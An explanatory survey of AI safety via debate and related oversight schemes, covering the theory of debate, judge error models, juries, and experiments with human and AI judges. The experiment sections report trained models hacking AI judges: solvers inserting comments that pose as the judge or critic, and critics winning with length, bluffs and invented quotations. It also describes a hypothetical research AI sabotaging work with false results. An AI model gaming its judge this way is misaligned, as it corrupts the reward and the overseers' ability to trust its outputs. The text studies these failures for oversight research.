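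Garrabrant's well-intentioned aliens would do as well as people at tracking a shuffled card, but choosing a transit system also involves weighing longer journeys for a few people against savings for everyone. Christiano and colleagues argue that iterated amplification therefore needs a person, because the goal exists only in how that person combines the replies. A different person would teach the system different priorities, and replacing the person with a program would teach it the programmer's priorities.

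The same replacement doesn't work for HCH, because its definition refers to what Hugh would answer and defines nothing without him or another person. With a program in Hugh's place, the equation describes a program that calls itself, which may be useful but is not anyone's considered judgment.

HCH's answers can also fail to reflect a person's judgment even though every copy in the tree is that person. Suppose each copy follows a simple rule, such as replying 1 unless both of the replies it receives are 1. A large enough tree of such copies can run any computer program, and the answer then depends on the program rather than on what Hugh thinks. Christiano's post describes a related tension. If Hugh is more guarded about what he accepts from the machine, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but less capable.

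## Debate in theory: the judge as an oracle with limited errors

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, and a mistake in any part can spoil the answer. Debate uses a similar tree of questions, but a person checks only one branch. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each attacks the weakest part of the other's case, and a judge settles the small point they end up disagreeing on. The judge has to be right about such points, so every proof about debate includes an assumption about how people judge.

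### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game between two AI systems, which they call Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system learns to beat an opponent that is also improving.

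Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans toward Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind, so the judge never has to compare everything about the two places. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because switching concedes that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

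Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by being honest. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Judges should also reward a debater who admits not knowing the answer and shows that the question is too hard to settle in a debate of that length. After training, the systems can answer questions without debating.

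### How a simple judge can settle a huge question

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points to the upper half, which contains only two. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second part. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

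If Alice had given the right total, she could have given true figures at every split, and Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ in this way takes only 100 splits, although no computer could test all 2¹⁰⁰ numbers one by one.

The same halving works for a computation with exponentially many steps, as long as the contents of the computer's memory are short enough to state. Alice states what the memory will contain at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half that he says is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues used this argument to prove that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its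 square.

The judge in this theorem is a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, it can settle only questions that it can work out for itself. If one AI system may show it evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, just as people who can't solve a sudoku can check a completed one. With two debaters who make one statement each, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

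where H is the judge, q is the question, and an output of 1 is a verdict for Alice. The formula means that Alice has a statement x to which Bob has no successful reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and a polynomial number of turns gives PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that the judge is never wrong about the final point and that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge far weaker than the debaters need not limit what they can prove, as long as the judge is right about small questions. Irving and colleagues also note that people might fail this condition, because a judge who already believes Alice's false opening statement may reject any argument against it, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

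### The judge and the debaters' idea of the judge

Debate involves two models of the human judge. One is the designers' explicit assumption about how the judge answers. The other emerges as the debaters learn which arguments the judge will accept. A debater needs this knowledge to choose a point the judge will get right, but can also use it to choose one the judge will get wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, represent human judgment as a single oracle that both the judge and the debaters can consult. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question without revealing how. A query from the judge stands for asking human raters, and a query from a debater stands for predicting what raters would say, using knowledge from pretraining and earlier debates. The proofs therefore assume that the debaters' predictions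 match the raters' verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, since it requires them to simulate human judgment very accurately on any question. They list as an open problem whether a roughly correct simulation would be enough.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the plan says to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of raters would see a flaw in it. Bob objects, so the judge asks raters whether they see one. If the share who do is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins. She wins even if the study is sound and those raters have misunderstood its design, while a debater who gave a low estimate because the study is sound would lose. The protocol rewards debaters for predicting the raters' judgments, whether or not those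 judgments are correct.

### What later protocols assume

The doubly-efficient protocol makes two requirements of the original game more realistic. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgments also doesn't grow with the length of the task, so raters would read only a few sentences of a long contract.

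This number depends instead on K, the task's sensitivity to raters' answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. Even with K = 1, the published protocol would collect about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the number of verdicts grows, and is not yet a practical procedure.

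Doubly-efficient debate also covers only arguments that a person could in principle check in full. Outside that class, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may be sure that the original claim is false, but he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false subclaim.

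In prover–estimator debate, from 2025, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each one instead of having to find the flaw. The scoring is meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. It works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. AISI lists a test with human participants among the experiments still needed.

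*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching the lie. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry would overturn it, and a random pick would find that entry only 1 time in 50. Bob can instead win by showing that Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors.

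The debate continues in the same way on the paper that Bob picks. With five levels, Bob catches a lie in at least 1 debate in about 1,000, so a few thousand repetitions will almost certainly expose it. Checking every subclaim would take 9.5 billion checks. In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Prover–estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average across questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

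In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one method, Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, Bob points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that entry. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits: 20 to find the disputed step, and 3 for its result and two inputs. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

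| Protocol or result | Assumption about the judge | Assumption about the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Always right about small questions | Unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Gives each answer with a fixed probability | Accurate predictions of those probabilities |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | Small changes in the answers don't change the conclusion | Limited computing power |
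| Debate query complexity (2026) | Never wrong, but reads very little | Unlimited computing power |
| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Same answer every time; small changes don't change the conclusion | Limited computing power |

Having the judge read less saves human time, but a single verdict can then decide the whole debate, and the debaters choose what that verdict is about.

### A judge who is wrong about 1 percent of questions

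Doubly-efficient debate averages out raters' random errors but not the systematic errors they share. In a study of 369 people, rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a weaker assumption than a perfect judge. The judge H may be systematically wrong, but only on a small fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones:

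P( H(x) is wrong ) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

To make debate safe under this assumption, Irving lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, provided these questions make up at most a fraction ε of μ. Bob's changes stand in for the worst set of errors the judge might be making. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

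Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice's claim is true if most of 300 relevant questions have the answer yes, and the judge says yes to all of them. Bob can change 100 of these, but Alice still wins by 200 to 100. With only 150 relevant questions, Bob's changes leave Alice with 50 against 100, and she loses even if the judge had every answer right. The rule therefore rejects true claims that rest on too few questions. This could be a large problem if μ covers an enormous range of questions, because everything relevant to one dispute may fit inside 1 percent of it, and Bob could overwrite it all.

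A harder problem is choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure the judge's error rate. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 percent of the questions that people ordinarily meet and right about the rest. If the debaters steer half of their debates toward decisive questions in that 1 percent, the judge will decide those debates wrongly. The debaters may not need to know where the judge's errors are, because training rewards whatever wins.

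Developers can see which questions come up in debates by watching the trained debaters, but they can't see how often people ordinarily encounter each question. Whichever distribution they choose, they are still assuming that people's errors stay within ε. Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could test this experimentally when many of the questions have no known correct answer. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, but this sets ε by usefulness instead of safety.

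Bob also can't list every answer he would overwrite, because there are too many possible questions. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The judge can ask Cliff whether to reject a given question, and resets Cliff after each answer so that no answer can depend on earlier ones. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers to reject, which could be very hard. It is also less clear what the rule achieves when debaters have limited computing power.

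### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the system through debate and continue this training while the system is in use. They would then have to show that:

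- the system has learned to play the debate game well;
- a system that plays it well is rarely wrong;
- its error rate won't rise during use;
- the company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The claim that a good debater is rarely wrong depends on human judgment. Buhl and colleagues support it by comparing debate with an ideal process, M, that follows every argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch. M would be too large to run. Irving separates the question of whether M, and anything close to it, is safe from the question of whether training produces something close to M. Systematic human bias can make M unsafe, and then even a protocol that reproduced M perfectly would not help.

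M could also fail with careful judges. Alice might use "tested" to mean "tested on one computer" in one subclaim and "tested on every customer's computer" in another. A judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this by requiring separate copies of a debater to give consistent answers, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

Buhl and colleagues expect an AI system to simulate the human judges. Like a reward model, this simulator can mispredict people or copy their mistakes, so developers must limit both kinds of error. If people are wrong on 2 percent of the questions and the simulator departs from them on 3 percent, its verdicts could be wrong on up to 5 percent. The simulator might also misrepresent people's judgments on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

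Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judgment with trial debates. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with known answers, although people who judge well there may not judge well in other subjects. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the judges' error rate would have to be.

The sketch limits the system to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, partly because Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased about these, though they still expect reasoning failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that human judgment is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the limit helps much. Irving likewise observes that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

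Before the company used a research paper written by the system, the paper would have to pass several debates in a row. Like voting among copies of Hugh, this doesn't protect against a mistake that every judge makes. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

### When a jury makes things worse

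Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than a single judge. Voudouris (2026) discussed this remedy as "debate-by-jury" in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about AISI's work. He argued that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's cognitive blind spots. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify errors when jurors share biases.

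The idea that a jury can be more accurate than a single judge goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. But if each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a 1996 result by Austen-Smith and Banks that correlated voters can do worse than individuals.

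Suppose that each juror is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary questions but only 30 percent of the time in a blind spot that all the jurors share. One question in 100 falls in the blind spot, but debaters steer half of the decisive questions there. A jury of 11 decides by majority:

| Questions | One juror is right | The jury is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90% | over 99.9% |
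| Questions in the blind spot | 30% | 8% |
| A random sample of all questions | 89% | 99% |
| Decisive questions in debates | 60% | 54% |

The jury does much better than one juror on a random sample of questions, but worse in the debates. A developer who tested juries only on ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that they make better debate judges. The choice of μ raises the same problem.

Jurors with different blind spots do much better. If a question falls in the blind spots of only 3 of the 11 jurors, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. Developers would therefore gain more from a varied jury than from a larger one, but they would need to know roughly where people's blind spots are. Discussion among jurors can also make the verdict worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that, in panels that lacked diversity, judges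 in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, although weighted voting helped human judges.

### The removal test

Without a judge, nobody wins the debate and training has no signal. But the judge doesn't have to be human, because the proofs don't depend on how the oracle reaches its answers. Irving and colleagues, much like Shah, describe AlphaZero as debate with the rules of Go in place of the judge.

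With a program as judge, debate can still settle questions the program couldn't answer alone, such as how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰, but each question must break down into points the program can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to interview a job candidate, given a résumé and past work. A program could judge that debate only if someone first wrote down what makes a candidate worth interviewing, and those criteria would be another explicit human model.

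Debaters would still model the judge if a program replaced the human judge, because they would learn what the program accepts, as o3 did with its graders. An honest debater also needs a model of the judge, because pointing out a flaw wins only if the judge can recognize it.

Modeling the judge as an oracle assumes very little about people, because it leaves out how they reach their answers. Li and colleagues proved that any protocol that uses human judgment only as a black box needs at least about as many queries as their own protocol to find a false subclaim, so doing better requires assumptions about how people's answers to different questions are related. Extending debate to harder questions may therefore require a more detailed human model.

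## Debate in experiments: how human and AI judges hold up

Researchers have tested how often human and AI judges of debates are right. Some have also trained debaters against a judge to see how long its verdicts stay reliable.

The early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about long stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Michael describes it as a stand-in for RLHF in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also found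 gains with AI debaters, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. But when Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters in a 2024 study, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early gain probably came from debaters supplying facts that the judge lacked.

### Human judges who start out wrong

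In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know well, such as mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them and then lost interest. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the participants chose again.

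| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, though, because that group started below 50 percent, with 38 of 92 people right before the debate and 53 after it. If the debate had only left everyone guessing, about 46 would have been right on average, and 53 or more would have been right about 9 percent of the time. The study therefore shows that people moved toward the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that they can reliably find it.

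The voting results came from a reanalysis of individual answers, not from groups that met to vote. Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident judgments were right more often. After a debate, 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Developers could train on only the confident verdicts, but they would have to discard more than 70 percent of all verdicts. Discussion did not help. Groups that talked over the debate for up to ten minutes were right 63.0 percent of the time before talking and 62.2 percent after.

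### Rhetoric with the evidence held fixed

Liu and colleagues, whose study of 369 people came up in the previous section, asked whether a debater can win votes without better evidence. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques:

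- anchoring, which uses what the judge hears early to shape how they take the rest;
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon that adds no information.

The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the side that was right and sometimes to the side that was wrong, to separate its effect from the effect of being right. The overall shift toward the side using a technique was 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, because far fewer people saw each technique. The study therefore doesn't show which techniques work.

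The researchers also had six AI models judge every rewritten debate, and kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. An average attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect than the debates they kept. But debate training also reinforces whatever sways the judge, and does so over many more attempts, so it may select more strongly than the researchers did.

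Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the order was fixed within each story. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier to solve.

Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side had used a technique. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. This suggests that people can discount a trick they notice, but people who disbelieved a side may instead have found its style more suspicious.

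### Why debate can both help and mislead

These two results are compatible because Carro's team compared the same people before and after a debate, while Liu's team compared debates with and without a trick. Suppose the side that is right wins 60 percent of fair debates, and a trick raises the chance of winning by 8.6 points for whichever side uses it. If the right side uses the trick in half of the debates and the wrong side uses it in the other half, the judge is right 68.6 percent of the time in the first half and 51.4 percent in the second, which still averages 60 percent. If only the wrong side uses it, accuracy falls to 51.4 percent, and a trick that added more than 10 points would make the judge wrong more often than right.

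In this example, a debater gains 20 points by switching from the wrong side to the right one and 8.6 by using the trick, so training would teach it to do both. Debate stays useful as long as debaters gain more from being right than from using tricks, but neither study measured how these gains change over long training. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so their results describe average debates, not the worst ones a debater could steer toward.

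Human judges may also do well without judging the arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. They found that people could have gained much of this advantage on factual questions by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy provides no oversight once the model is more accurate than the person on every question. In their test with 192 people, the model alone got 75 percent of hard two-choice questions right. People who could chat with it got 69 percent, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the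 answers were wrong. The debates in Carro's study rule out simple deference because the same model argued both sides.

### AI judges, alone and in panels

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training text and so learned little from the debate.

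To imitate mistaken people, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after. Other models improved with the same instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4 to 20 percent. It is unclear how well these figures measure whether debate changes minds, because the instructions told judges both to answer from a given perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have just been following instructions.

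Panels of AI judges helped little. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from five different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably change final accuracy. Panels with varied models also had varied personas, so the study can't separate their effects. Outside debate, *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge juries from a group of five small models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, and jury theory predicts that voting won't help in that case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap, with a jury of three language models repeating another judge's confident error in 82 of 83 cases.

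### Training against a weaker judge

Debate is a training method, but most experiments have used models that were already trained. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly raise judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about stories the judge couldn't read.

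Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether debate improves the trained model itself. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is calculated. It is usually called judge hacking when the errors are a judge's.

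The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. They compared three ways of setting the reward:

1. With the judge alone, the model writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the share of votes in favor.
2. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and tries to show that it is wrong before the judge votes. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r.
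3. In answer-checked training, a program compares the final answer with the correct one.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | What happened with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

The score was 74.7 with debate, 72.6 with the judge alone and 77.3 with the answer checker, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the other two. The two-point gain is small, and the results come from three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer checker. The researchers admit that their statistics overstate the certainty, because they counted repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

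The difference after the peak is more important. The team tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, and found that it fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop there, so a method that maintains its peak accuracy is more useful than one that reaches it briefly.

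Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of its answers contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert these comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, as in RLHF's comparisons, but the solver learned to exploit this version faster than the single-solution one.

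### The critic needs a word limit

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words fixed the problem, but a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

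The standard prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, and it sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of a problem. It behaved the same way when the prompt told it to argue against every solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because developers keep only the solver after training, and they compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. They were less happy with critics that wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw.

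Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different result. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton's team points out that Wells's model could already solve most problems in the easier dataset, and that the judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones. Wells's team had to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason. In Kenton's experiment, the model still had much to learn about both solving and criticizing.

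This could be part of the explanation, since a critic with little left to learn about mathematics can increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. It can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton's own critics hacked the judge on the harder problems until the researchers imposed a word limit.

Another of Kenton's experiments shows why honest criticism is hard to learn. When the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Yet the same model learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when they rewarded it for that alone. The critic could recognize the truth but struggled to convince the judge, which the researchers suspect was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Debate theory, however, assumes that a true objection will persuade the judge.

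### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. They did no training. In each of five pairings, a stronger model answered coding or logic problems and a weaker one judged the answers, with or without a critic. They scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect answers. A critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. In one of the three, the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt.

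Two conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the others: the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the failures, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Having a more capable critic was not enough, since the critic was the more capable model in all five pairings. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can only suggest a rule. After adding a mathematics test in June, they described the condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?* as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

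Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Against that judge, the critic won with bluffs, such as invented quotations, and letting the solver reply undid much of the damage.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training with best-of-n sampling. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and the researchers looked at which solutions would win if each side kept its best efforts. On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But using the critic's most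 effective critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. Kenton's team reports the opposite from preliminary training runs, in which a critic that didn't train was no better than no critic.

The two methods may differ because best-of-n sampling can only pick among solutions the model already writes for one problem. A solver in training can learn a trick that works on every problem, such as posing as the judge, and a fixed critic can't learn to counter it. Arcadia's group says its method can't study such tricks.

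### How fast and how far a judge fails

Kenton's team says judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether this gap matters or only the judge's quality. He trained two very small models on grade-school math problems, with no critic, against judges that were mostly larger. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that was correct fell from 33 to 25 percent.

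The wrong answers that judges accepted were not obvious tricks. In one problem, three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest of the main judges accepted this.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings). The size gap between judge and model was a poorer predictor. A judge six times as large as the model in training was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge that was only five times as large as its own, larger opponent. If the size gap determined how quickly judges were fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. But with 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's initial ability from that of the size gap. Only one pairing had a judge smaller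 than the model, so the result provides little evidence about judges far less capable than the systems they oversee, which is the case debate is meant for.

### What an AI judge shows about a human one

Experiments with AI judges show most clearly what happens when debaters train against a judge that doesn't change. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong training against a fixed source of reward to find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. Human judges also have flaws, and Liu's results suggest that most people don't notice when someone exploits theirs.

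AI judges are a poorer guide to which flaws matter. Length seems to sway both human and AI judges, although verbosity alone had no significant effect in Liu's study. That study also gives some evidence that their weaknesses overlap, since tricks that worked on at least one of six AI models also swayed people. But the researchers showed people only debates that had passed this screening, so nobody knows whether a trick's success on the AI models predicted its success on people. Other weaknesses probably don't carry over. For example, a person is unlikely to accept a solution because it contains a comment falsely attributed to the judge.

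AI judges also know different things than human judges do. On Carro's questions, AI judges without assigned beliefs were right about 80 percent of the time before any debate, and people about half. An AI judge that already knows the answer can't show how debate helps someone who doesn't. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways. They add that the comparison may still be fair if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

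### The removal test

Cost is one reason to replace human judges. Each of Wang's shorter runs, which used tiny models, needed 64 verdicts at each of 150 steps, or 9,600 in all. Liu paid participants a base of $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes. At one verdict per session, human judges would need about 2,400 hours for one run and cost $43,200 in base payments. Using eight votes per answer, as Kenton did, would multiply both figures by eight.

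Kenton's results show that an AI judge's verdicts can be a good enough training signal to improve a model, although the answer checker did better than the judge in that experiment. Debate is meant for tasks that no program can check, such as judging whether code is easy to maintain. On those tasks, an AI judge has to apply human standards it learned from text and ratings, and no experiment described here tested whether debate keeps its verdicts consistent with those standards.

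Brown-Cohen and Kenton have people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, instead of judging outputs. Audits have a weakness, because Recchia's team found that people who research a model's answers can grow more confident in the wrong ones.

The rules also reflect assumptions about the judge. Kenton's team limited the length of the critic's arguments because the team had learned that the judge preferred long ones. The team could see the harm this preference caused because the mathematics problems had known answers. On a task without known answers, a rising reward would look like success. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking such tasks with a more powerful AI judge that is not used in training, but developers would need a reason to trust that judge other than its own verdicts.

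## Approval as the definition of the target or as evidence about it

In training, a judge's verdict can define a good action as one the judge would approve of, as in Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents. It can also be treated as evidence about something else, such as what a user wants, as in assistance games. That evidence may be misleading.

### Choosing what an overseer would approve of

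In 2014, Christiano described an agent called Arthur, which works for a person called Hugh, as in HCH. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* expresses this as choosing the action a with the highest

V(a) = the extent to which the human operator would consider a to be good, upon reflection

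A chess program that maximizes its chance of winning plays moves that work, whether or not anyone can see why. Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are good, so Arthur's play is limited by whichever of them is weaker.

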